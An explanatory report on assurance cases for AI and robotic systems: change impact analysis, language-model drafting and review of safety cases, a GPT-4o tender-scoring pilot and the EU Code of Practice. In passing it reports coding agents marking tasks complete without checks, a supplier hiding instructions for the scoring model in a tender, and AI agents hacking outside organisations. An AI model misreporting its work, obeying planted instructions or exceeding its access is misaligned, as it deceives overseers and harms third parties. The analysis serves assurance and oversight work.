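The model counts some missions as successes even though the robot finishes them below its 30% minimum charge. The chance that the robot completes all four moves and meets only safe radiation is (0.99 × 0.90)⁴, or about 63%. In those missions it uses 80% of its charge and finishes with 20%. The model allows this because it checks the battery only before each move. A safety case that quoted only the probability of success would not show the problem, but it would show up in another of the 17 properties, the probability of staying safe and above the minimum charge.

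### How the tool rebuilds the argument

The team also wrote PRISM2GSN, a plug-in for the Eclipse programming environment. It works as follows:

1. An engineer saves the file that lists the properties.
2. The plug-in runs PRISM on the robot's model and reads the results.
3. It writes a new argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal states that the robot satisfies the set of properties. Below it is one goal for each property, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution.
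4. The engineer opens the argument in AdvoCATE, an editor for safety cases.

This prevents copying errors and stops an old result from remaining in a diagram after PRISM has produced a new one. But the plug-in watches the property file, so changing only the radiation rates in the model file would apparently not start it. Engineers also still link the RoboChart proofs by hand, a step that *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) aims to automate.

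The generated argument also contains little reasoning. It divides the claim "the properties hold" into 17 properties but does not explain why those 17 are enough to make the robot safe.

The rest of the framework is still a plan. Monitors on the running robot would reopen a claim when an assumption fails, much as a safety performance indicator does. Each piece of evidence would carry an estimate of the resources needed to produce it again, so that engineers could decide what to redo first.

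### Finding everything that depends on a change

Engineers call the general method change impact analysis. It has five steps:

1. Store the safety case as a graph in which each link records that one element depends on another.
2. When an artefact changes, find everything that depends on it directly, then everything that depends on those elements, and continue until nothing new turns up.
3. Mark all of these elements as stale.
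4. Rerun the tests and proofs that software can run alone.
5. Send the affected argument steps to a person.

Suppose the inspection robot is given a neural network that recognises people in its camera images, and the wrapper stops the robot when the network detects someone. The top claim is that the robot does not hit anyone working in the store. The network then misses several people in white protective suits, so the team retrains it.

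| Evidence | Depends on | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects the person in 300 recorded encounters | Network, camera, recordings | Stale, rerun overnight |
| The network reports a person within 0.1 seconds | Network, on-board computer | Stale, rerun in minutes |
| Proof that the wrapper orders a stop after a report | Wrapper design | Valid |
| The robot stops within 0.4 metres | Motors, tyres, floor | Valid |
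| Site staff confirm that the recordings resemble the people who enter | Recordings, site | Valid |

The claims that the network detects people and reports them in time are no longer supported, and neither is the top claim. The claims about the wrapper and the brakes are still supported, so the team does not have to repeat the proof, the braking test or the staff review.

The detection test now passes, but a person still has to review the argument step above it, which assumes that the network was not trained on the 300 recordings. An engineer trying to fix the problem with white suits might have trained the network on the recordings it failed, and a perfect score may then only mean that the network has memorised them. Software can flag this if someone has linked the argument step to the training data. Without that link, the software reruns the test and marks the claim as supported.

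*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) warns that stale evidence can look current when nobody has recorded what it depends on. Redoing everything after each change avoids this but wastes work that is still valid. Recording too many dependencies, however, causes false alarms. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a literature review which found that impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic, and *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method that requires people to remove the false alarms by hand. If every retraining sends one engineer forty argument steps to review, the engineer may start approving them unread.

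Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes grading both the dependency and the change.

| Size of the change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | Nothing to do | Nothing to do |
| Minor | Retest | Review | Nothing to do |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support an existing permission to operate until a stated deadline, but not a new permission. Invalid evidence no longer supports its claim. If the robot's retraining counts as a major change, the detection test becomes invalid. The timing test then needs a retest if the team has graded its dependency as relevant.

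Evidence with no recorded dependencies needs a retest after anything larger than a patch. This default is sensible because a missing link may just mean that nobody considered the dependency. The scheme does not account for the combined effects of many small patches, so Srivastava advises organisations to set a limit on them.

Changes to a neural network are harder to grade than changes to ordinary software, because an extra hour of training may barely affect the network's behaviour or may make it miss people it used to detect. A team should probably treat any new weights as a major change until tests show otherwise. Srivastava demonstrates the scheme only on an invented customer-service agent and says that nobody has validated it.

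### Drafts for the Cyber Resilience Act

Someone also has to write the initial graph. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to meet cybersecurity requirements and show in technical documentation that they do. A small company's evidence may be scattered across design documents, test reports and internal records, and the company may have no specialist to match it to the law.

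In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this for PATROLIoT, a wildfire monitor made by Catalink. The device has environmental sensors and a camera, and uses machine learning to detect fire or smoke. It is not on the Act's lists of important or critical products, so Catalink does its own assessment.

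The researchers give a language model one legal requirement at a time, along with a product description of fewer than 1,800 characters. The model searches Catalink's documents, reads the passages it finds and refines its search. It then writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence, in which each piece of evidence should name its source. The whole system runs on local computers, which keeps confidential documents away from outside services.

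The system produced 70 drafts covering seven requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 (86%) named a source. The researchers treat the other 49 as a sign of gaps in the documentation, though the search may also have missed some documents. They point out that the 86% figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. For example, a link to the report of a failed security test would count as a named source.

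A second, smaller model checks whether each piece of evidence supports its claim. The researchers trained it on 40 of the drafts, using the links in them as examples of good support and unrelated pairs as examples of bad support. Because the first model made those links, the second model also learned from any that were wrong.

The researchers tested this checker on an independent auditor's records for the same product. The best version got 21 of 24 pairs right (88%). With so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 68% and 97%. A version that also used the intermediate steps of the argument got 83% on 30 pairs. When the researchers trained this second version on examples written without access to Catalink's documents, its accuracy fell to 70%, so the documents probably helped.

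PATROLIoT's product owner then reviewed 60 of the checkers' predictions. The owner agreed with only 42% of the predictions from the version that had scored 88%, and rated its explanations 2.5 out of 5 for trust. The highest agreement for any version was 50%. The owner is also one of the paper's authors, which could have biased the ratings upwards, so the low scores are hard to dismiss. The paper does not explain the gap between the owner's 42% agreement and the 88% score.

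For now, the search is probably the most useful part for a small company. A list of documents that may support each requirement saves time even if a person has to redraw the argument.

Wrong links do more damage than clumsy wording because change impact analysis follows the links. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared safety cases generated by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with human-written ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong links, the generated links scored 0.18 in one collection and 0.50 in another. These figures are rough because the two collections contain only seven human-written safety cases, and the method often paired elements with very different wording.

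### Language models as reviewers

A language model might be able to catch such mistakes by reviewing the safety case. Yu and colleagues had four models from 2024 and early 2025 review four published safety and security cases, including one for an infusion pump. They used four review criteria, three prompt styles and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews.

The models did find real faults. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that nothing supported the infusion pump's goal that "Overinfusion" is mitigated, and it suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. But all four models sometimes hallucinated, for example by referring to elements that did not exist. They also missed some duplicate identifiers, which a short script would find.

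The models did not agree with each other either. Yu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and the results ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. One model's approval of a safety case was therefore little help in predicting another's. The researchers say human reviewers are still needed.

Today's models are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what they can do. What the study can show about any model is also limited, because it had no agreed list of the faults in each safety case. Instead, one of the researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were, so a review could score well and still miss the worst fault.

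A better test would plant known faults and count how many the reviewer finds. Two faults from SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, are good candidates. A model might easily spot the first, that SMIRK's test report allowed 3% where the requirement allowed 1%. To find the second, the high miss rate for the construction worker, it would have to break down the results by type of pedestrian, which means working with the data as well as the argument.

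### Where each element came from

Reviewers need to know where each element of a safety case came from, whether a person or a model wrote it. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model drafts part of an argument and a program with fixed rules accepts or rejects it. Each claim must link to evidence from an approved source or be labelled as an assumption for a person to approve. For every element the model wrote, the system records the model and prompt versions, the documents retrieved and any human edits.

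An auditor could use this record to find, for example, every claim drafted with a prompt later found to be faulty. The rules cannot stop a model from attaching a genuine but irrelevant document to a claim. The paper presents a design with examples but no practical trial.

The records themselves also need protection, because someone could quietly edit an old test result. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, describe a log for the work of AI coding agents that makes such edits visible. Software can only add records to the end of the log. For each record it calculates a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the input, and includes the previous record's hash in the calculation:

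hash of record *n* = SHA-256(hash of record *n* − 1, followed by record *n*).

Suppose someone edits record 120 to show that the robot's network missed 0 of 300 people instead of 4. The hash of record 120 and all later hashes will no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so an outsider such as the assessor should keep a copy of the latest hash. Even then, the hashes can only show that nobody has changed the record since it was written, not that the tester counted correctly.

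Khan and K S built a log of 42,398 events from 45 real working sessions. The log takes up about 15 megabytes, and a laptop can check all of it in a third of a second. When they altered one record, the check detected the change.

The sessions also show why an agent's own report is poor evidence. After correction for classification errors, an estimated 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit. Agents marked 322 tasks as complete after editing, 186 of them (58%) with no check in between. All the sessions come from the computer of the first author, who also audited the classification, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

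In the proposed system, a task counts as verified only if it has been checked since the last edit. A safety case could apply the same rule to its evidence. The log must leave out secrets, because removing them later would break the chain. The raw session records contained 1,326 entries with what looked like passwords or access keys.

### A fresh result under a faulty argument step

Software can detect that evidence is missing, altered or out of date, but an up-to-date result does not show that the argument step it supports is sound. One of the inspection robot's published properties is an example. Its description is "Guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers entry into Caution mode", but its formula is true only if every mission includes a moment when radiation is at warning level and the robot is in Caution mode.

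At least 63% of missions in the model never encounter warning-level radiation, so the formula is false even if the wrapper works perfectly. If the radiation rates were much higher, the formula could be true even if the wrapper ignored some warnings, because it requires only one correct response per mission. The RoboChart property on speed commands is closer to the intended rule, so the design may be fine. But PRISM2GSN could copy this formula and its latest result into the argument after every change, with every link and hash correct, and the mistake would remain until someone compared the formula with its description.

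Critics of automation think it will make such mistakes harder to notice. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) examined 14 works on using language models for safety cases. Eight described a study of effectiveness. Most of these tested a model's knowledge of notation or compared its output with small published examples, which it might have seen in training. None showed that the method works on a full safety argument.

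Better models may overcome part of this objection, but the rest concerns people. Graydon and Lehman argue that thinking is the hard part of writing a safety case, so automating the typing saves little effort. Supervising a program's draft is also a different task from writing one, and they say nobody knows how well people do it.

Supporters reply that safety cases kept by hand already fall behind the software they describe. In *Safety Factories*, Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) want every software build to trigger a "safety build" that checks whether the claims still have enough evidence. Teams could tolerate gaps for a while, but everyone would see them. Nirujan and colleagues describe similar pipelines that block a model's release if it misses a safety threshold or has no verifiable record of its origin. This approach works well for stale evidence but is weaker for argument steps, because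 Cârlan and colleagues reduce manual review to a complementary check. One of these three researchers also works for a company developing a safety case platform.

Bloomfield (2025) has a better reply in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*. He wants software to take over the work of producing the document, but not the work of understanding the system. People would write and review general reasons, which he calls theories, and software would assemble the argument from them. One theory might be that 300 clean recordings support a miss rate below 1% if the recordings are independent and new to the network. Reviewers would examine this reasoning once, then check only whether the two conditions hold for each new network.

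Bloomfield's own experiments show how this could go wrong. He used a language model to translate 285 real safety claims into a simple logical form that software can process, and 36 of them (13%) lost or changed their meaning. For example, "internal and external non-nominal conditions" lost the words "internal and external". Translating the claims back into English exposed many omissions, but it can't expose an error that the model makes consistently in both directions. He also warns that people may scrutinise an argument less when a fluent program has helped to write it.

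His division of work would suit the robot's retraining. Software could find the two stale tests and rerun them overnight, and an engineer could check in the morning whether anyone had trained the network on the test recordings.

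## An AI system for evaluating government tenders

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026), by Lee, Zhu and colleagues at Data61, part of the Australian science agency CSIRO, includes a safety case for a pilot AI system that scores suppliers' bids for government contracts. Software could rerun the tests of the robot's network overnight because each recording either shows a person or doesn't, but nobody can mark a bid's score right or wrong in this way. Many public bodies want to use AI for such judgements.

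Normally two officials score each tender independently against criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk. They settle differences by discussion or with help from a third person. The pilot replaces one official with GPT-4o, which receives the tender, the policy documents and the scoring rules in its prompt. The team did not train the model on past decisions, because a model trained that way could have matched the officials by copying earlier scores.

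A tender has no definitive correct score. Officials have always disagreed about scores, and later events don't settle these disagreements because the agency never sees how the losing bidders would have performed.

The model might score the same tender differently on different days, favour a certain writing style, or follow an instruction that a supplier has hidden in its document. The remaining official might also start to rely on the model's score. Losing bidders can go to court. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) describes one company that did so over a $450 million US Army contract, alleging that the Army had misused AI in making the award. The United States has no federal acquisition rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (Federal News Network, 2026). An agency facing such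 a lawsuit would need a record of why it relied on the system, and a safety case could provide one.

Lee and colleagues do not name the agency that owns the pilot. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has worked with Data61 to develop a very similar system for suppliers who apply to join its panel of approved IT contractors. Under the DTA's *AI transparency statement*, each IT system has an owner and each use of AI has an executive sponsor. The owner and sponsor are jointly responsible for monitoring the system, complying with the law and reducing harm, and answer to the agency's Executive Board. The company that supplies the language model is outside this chain of responsibility, although it can change how the system behaves.

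### The claim and its evidence

Lee and colleagues sort claims into three types and arguments into six. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Type | Example for a tender system |
|---|---|
| **Claims** | |
| Assertion-based: safe outright, or compared with something else | The new process is no worse than two officials |
| Constrained: safe within stated limits | The system is safe for IT tenders written in English |
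| Capability-limited: safe because of what the system can't do | The AI cannot reject a tender |
| **Arguments** | |
| Demonstrative | Testing, access controls and human review together meet the agency's criteria |
| Comparative | The AI and an official disagree no more often than two officials do |
| Risk-based | The rate of inconsistent decisions is below a set limit |
| Causal | Long tenders scored badly because the software cut off their last pages, and engineers have fixed this |
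| Capability-oriented | The software has no command for rejecting a tender |
| Normative | The process follows the government's procurement rules |

They also list seven families of evidence: tests and user studies, comparisons with a benchmark, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, operating data, and analysis of a model's internal workings. The types overlap by design, and one safety case can use several.

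The team chose to claim that the new process for evaluating tenders is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the human one. The main argument is comparative, and a risk-based argument supports it. The team left out a normative argument because procurement policy already accepts evaluation by two officials.

The evidence comes from 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of officials scored them, and so did pairs made up of the AI and an official. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the mixed pairs 2.8%, so the marginal risk, meaning the change in risk from switching, was

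2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2 percentage points.

The team also set a limit of 5% and reports, with 95% confidence, that the mixed pairs stayed below it. The team concludes that agencies can safely adopt the system.

The published results cover less than the claim does. The formula for marginal risk has nine dimensions, including fairness, security and privacy, but the results include a figure only for consistency. The team also measured fairness and the quality of the written justifications but didn't report the results. Monitoring after adoption is only a recommendation. Because the tenders were synthetic, the trial provides little evidence of how well the model would evaluate tenders from real suppliers who are trying hard to win.

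The threshold is also unclear. The paper uses the same symbol for the difference between the two processes (−0.2 points) and for the mixed pairs' own rate (2.8%), so the 5% could limit either. Mixed pairs could pass with an inconsistency rate of 8% if it limits the difference, or 5% if it limits the rate. Both are well above the officials' 3%, so passing would not show that mixed pairs are "no worse". The paper does not explain the choice of 5%.

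If 2.8% is a share of the 200 tenders, it is five or six tenders. A process with a true rate of 5% would produce five or fewer about 6% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time. The result therefore falls just short of the standard used for the tunnel camera, which allows a bad system to pass at most one time in twenty. The team used bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data and is only approximate when the counts are this low. The 0.2-point advantage is less than half a tender, and the true difference could plausibly be three points in either direction.

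### When the present process is poor

A comparative claim is weakened by any faults in the process it uses as a baseline. If officials tend to favour familiar suppliers, an AI with the same bias will agree with them and pass. "No worse" also has no definite meaning unless someone has measured how well the officials do.

The DTA measured how often its officials agreed, using 268 past applications. Officials rate a supplier's case study from one to five, and ratings within one point of each other count as agreement. Two officials agreed 81% of the time, and the AI agreed with an official 84% of the time, according to iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews*. The officials therefore disagreed in 19% of cases, which would have failed a 5% limit. That is more than six times the rate for the human pairs in the synthetic trial, though the two trials may define disagreement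 differently.

On 268 applications, a three-point advantage could easily be chance, and the DTA planned a larger test on 6,448. More data would not fix a second problem, which is that a useless reviewer can score well on agreement. Suppose officials give 8% of case studies a one, 22% a two, 40% a three, 22% a four and 8% a five. A program that gives everything a three then agrees with them in

22% + 40% + 22% = 84% of cases,

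and its average distance from their rating is

(0.44 × 1) + (0.16 × 2) = 0.76 points.

The DTA's AI had exactly these results, 84% and 0.76, compared with 81% and 0.92 for two officials. Nothing suggests that it always gave a three. The DTA's third measure, correlation, would reveal a program that did, because a constant score doesn't vary with anyone else's scores. iTnews doesn't report the correlation, which a reviewer should ask for first.

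High agreement can also mean that the second reviewer contributes little. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals and found little overlap between the points raised by independent human reviewers. If the same is true of tender evaluation, a second official is valuable partly for noticing what the first one missed, and an AI that mostly confirms the first score would be a poor substitute.

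The best defence of a comparative claim is that it fits the agency's decision. The agency has to evaluate tenders somehow, and if the new process is no worse in any respect that matters, switching does no harm. This is a good reason to switch, but it doesn't make either process safe, so the claim should be only that the new process is "no worse". Lee and colleagues defend the claim on the grounds that policy already accepts the human process, which shows that the process is legitimate, but not that it is good.

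An agency can also establish correct answers for parts of the task. Some requirements are matters of fact, such as whether a tender includes the required insurance certificate, so testers can remove documents, add arithmetic errors and count how many of these faults each process catches. To assess value for money, a panel of experienced evaluators could study a sample of tenders at length and agree on scores. These scores would still be judgements, but the agency could use them to test the officials as well as the AI.

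A capability-limited claim avoids the problem because it does not depend on a correct score. According to *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (Pollock, 2025), the DTA's AI is not allowed to mark an application as unsuccessful or decide value for money. If its score differs greatly from the official's, or the case study receives an "unacceptable" rating, the AI's score is set aside and a second official reviews the application. The Evaluation Chair settles any remaining dispute. This protects suppliers well when the AI underrates them. The protection is weaker when the AI and the official are both too generous, although another official, the delegate, still reviews the cases on which they agree.

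### An update the agency did not make

The supplier of the language model might replace the model with a new version under the same name. Change impact analysis would then mark the agency's trial results as stale, but only if someone knew about the update.

Lee and colleagues' pattern for continually changing systems has four parts. A hypothetical agency could apply them as follows.

| Part of the pattern | What the agency does |
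|---|---|
| Versioned scope | Names the model version, prompt, scoring rules and kinds of tender that the claim covers |
| Comparison of old and new versions | Has both versions score the same 500 past tenders |
| Monitored measures | Rescores 100 fixed tenders every week and counts changed scores |
| Release records | Records who approved the new version, when and on what results |

Before comparing the two versions, the agency has to know how often the old one changes its score when it is run again on the same tender. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament into policy topics five times, with nothing changed between runs. On average, the results of any two runs differed on 2.78% of the questions. If the tender model varies as much, about 15 of the 500 scores would change without any update. If 60 scores change with the new version,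 the update has probably altered the model's behaviour, and officials should score those 60 tenders again without seeing which version gave which score.

If the new version changes only 15, that doesn't show that either version is right. Yorke also compared eight setups of the same model, with different prompts and output formats. For 191 of 1,199 questions, all eight gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one.

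The weekly check is meant to catch unannounced updates. Even if the model hasn't changed, about 3 of the 100 scores would. If changes are independent, nine or more scores would change by chance about once in six years, while an update that altered 15% of scores would change at least nine about 97% of the time. Nine is therefore a reasonable update trigger. Until the agency has finished the full comparison, it can stop using the AI's scores and go back to having two officials evaluate tenders, but only if it still employs enough people who know how.

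Comparing each version only with the previous one lets quality slip gradually. If each update is allowed to add one percentage point to the inconsistency rate, five updates can raise it from 3% to 8% without failing any comparison. The agency should therefore also compare each version with the original human baseline.

Much of this depends on the contract with the supplier. The DTA's *Reliability and safety* guidance tells agencies to ask how a provider handles versions and whether it is clear who is accountable if the product fails. An agency could go further and require notice of updates and a few weeks' access to both the old and new versions. Without that access, it can compare the new version only with whatever scores it saved from the old one.

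The scope can change without any change to the model. Gliddon (2026) reports in *New AI engineering category added to DMP2 marketplace* that the DTA's panel had a new category for AI engineering when it reopened to new sellers in November 2025. The test on 268 past applications can't have covered that category, so the DTA would need new evidence before extending the claim to it.

### Builder, validator and registry

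Lee and colleagues propose three tools for keeping such safety cases up to date and open to inspection, but none is yet part of a working system.

| Tool | Main user | What it would do | After the model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | The agency and its developers | Import risk assessments, test results and monitoring data into a versioned safety case | Add the comparison of versions and link it to the claim |
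| Validator | A regulator, government assurance body or accredited outside assessor | Check that the safety case is complete, that the evidence is authentic and that it meets relevant standards | Confirm that the results come from the new version |
| Registry | Auditors and other oversight bodies | Store approved safety cases from many agencies | Show what changed, and which other agencies use the same model |

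The registry could be especially useful for updates from outside suppliers, because one update may affect dozens of agencies on the same day. If one agency found a problem, the others would know to look for it.

Australia has partial counterparts. The DTA keeps an internal register of its uses of AI. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee* (2026), a government AI Review Committee announced in June 2026 gives agencies non-binding advice on new uses that still carry a high risk, before they go into service. The DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements* also requires agencies to revise their public statements on AI at least once a year and after a significant change in their approach. This rule triggers an update to the statement, but an agency could comply without repeating any tests.

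A validator would also need to know what counts as good enough. Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that both sets call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to organisations. The AI Act does much the same with accuracy. An agency could then pass by meeting a threshold it had set itself, unless the validator also examined the reasons for it.

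### A review of 112 studies

Lee and colleagues based their types and patterns on a review of the research literature up to August 2025. They searched four digital libraries and followed references, first from nine well-known papers and then from the studies they had selected. These searches produced about 3,100 results. At least two authors checked each selection step. They scored the 123 remaining studies on eleven questions about quality and relevance, dropped 11 and kept 112.

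The review found three common weaknesses in safety cases. First, many don't define an acceptable level of risk, and many that claim a system is "no worse" than a baseline don't state how well the baseline itself was assured. The tender case has much the same fault. Second, many don't state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. Third, at most about a tenth of the studies link claims both to monitoring in operation and to governance actions, such as suspending a system.

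The last figure is hard to check because the paper doesn't list the studies behind it. The paper's classification identifies 17 studies, about 15% of the total, that use operating data as evidence. The two figures may be consistent, since a study can cite operating logs without specifying what anyone must do when a problem appears in them. The review covers mostly academic papers, some of them not about AI, so companies and agencies may do more or less monitoring than it suggests.

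The tender case only partly links monitoring to action. It recommends continuous monitoring of agreement and fairness and gives a limit for inconsistency, but it doesn't specify who must act when the limit is passed or whether the AI stops scoring tenders in the meantime.

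## The EU Code of Practice and the report owed for each general-purpose model

The agency that scores tenders with GPT-4o can't control when the model changes. OpenAI can, and it has its own duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act calls such a model "general-purpose" because it can do many different tasks and other companies can build it into their products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those so capable that they could do serious harm across society. These duties apply to the model itself, whereas the duties for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for.

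Article 55 of the Act sets out four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU;
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

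The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, goes further than Article 55, which does not define how much risk is acceptable. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the work on its Safety and Security chapter. The chapter contains ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures.

The Code is voluntary, and providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The chapter states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so signing does not settle whether a provider complies with the Act.

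### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has had formal powers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover. The Next Web reported that the unit with these powers had 36 people.

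The AI Office has said that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and will use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

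In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission also wants information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

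All these steps are requests for information, which are the mildest of the AI Office's formal powers. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

### Most of a safety case, in any form

Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must contain most of what a safety case contains, although the chapter never uses the term "safety case".

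| Part of a safety case | Where the Code asks for it |
|---|---|
| Definition of "safe enough" | Measure 4.1: risk tiers or other criteria, with a safety margin |
| Scope | Measure 7.1: the model, its versions and its expected uses |
| Argument | Measure 7.2: a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable |
| Known ways the argument could fail | Measure 7.2: the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold |
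| Evidence | Measures 7.3 and 7.4: test results, safeguards and outside reports |
| Monitoring and update triggers | Measures 3.5 and 7.6 |

The Code does not require a provider to divide its justification into separate claims, state its argument steps or link each claim to its evidence. A provider could write ten pages of prose and attach two hundred pages of test results, and a reader would have to guess which result supports which sentence. When a result goes out of date, nobody can find the affected claims by following links. A provider may still use Goal Structuring Notation or another structured form, which would make the update rules much easier to comply with.

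The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market but does not approve it, so its review will usually come after release. A notified body, by contrast, examines a safety component for machinery before anyone can sell it.

The provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, containing the justification and any new information that changes the overall picture of risk. The test results can follow later, so the AI Office may have the justification without most of the evidence for up to three weeks.

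### Tiers and a safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, the provider sets tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
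- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

A model that reaches a tier isn't automatically barred from release. Each signatory also has a company-wide Safety and Security Framework, which describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what such a framework might look like for an imaginary developer.

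The Code then explicitly requires the provider to justify why using the tiers in this way keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Buhl and colleagues found that this step is missing when a developer simply shows that it followed its own framework.

The safety margin has to allow for possible improvements in the model after the assessment, possible failures of the tests to bring out its full ability, and possible ways round the safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but this definition gives no basis for choosing between a margin of 5 points and one of 20.

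### The justification and its evidence

The report should include the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). These are defeaters that the provider identifies in advance. They could be the most useful part of the report, because one of the update rules refers to them.

The quality of the entry depends on how specific the provider is. An engineer knows what to measure if the provider writes "The justification fails if any version available to customers scores above 40% on task set 3", but "The justification would fail if the model became significantly more dangerous" is too vague to act on.

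The evidence under Measure 7.3 includes all results of relevant evaluations and an explanation of how the provider ran and scored the tests. The provider must estimate the risk both with its safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out. It must also describe the limits of the safeguards and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

At least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs must accompany each relevant evaluation. This is a good check on scoring errors, because a reader can see whether the marking makes sense. But five examples reveal only common faults. If the scoring software wrongly marks one run in ten as a failure, the chance that at least one of the five shows the error is

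1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

With 30 examples, the chance would be about 96%. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and probably should whenever a score is close to a tier.

Measure 7.4 adds reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, where they exist. Providers must normally get an outside evaluation, with two exceptions. The first is when the provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the provider shows partly by the model scoring no higher on relevant benchmarks.

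The second exception relies on a comparative argument, which has the same weakness as the one for the tender system. The earlier model can be any model that was on the market before the chapter came out, provided the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through the Code's assessment. If it later loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or to complete the steps the company skipped.

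### When the report has to change

The provider must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds.

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| A condition that the provider listed under Measure 7.2 has come true | A customer version scores above the stated limit |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed or will change materially | Further training, new tools or more computing time per answer |
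| Its use, or the way it is built into other systems, has changed or will change materially | A chatbot model starts to run a company's servers |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | An agent breaks into another company |
| New developments show that the assessment is materially inaccurate | A better test reveals abilities that the old one missed |

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A "similar model" is one that appears, from public or private information, to have much the same abilities. It can come from another company, so one provider's accident can require its competitors to re-examine their reports.

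The deadline for an update depends on its cause. If the provider deliberately changes the model and plans to release the change, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before release. In other cases, it should finish them within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The assessment does not have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate, which is the principle behind change impact analysis. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most new evaluations.

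A calendar rule applies as well. If the model is among the provider's most capable on the market, the AI Office must receive an updated report at least every six months, unless:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report;
- the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month; or
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk identified.

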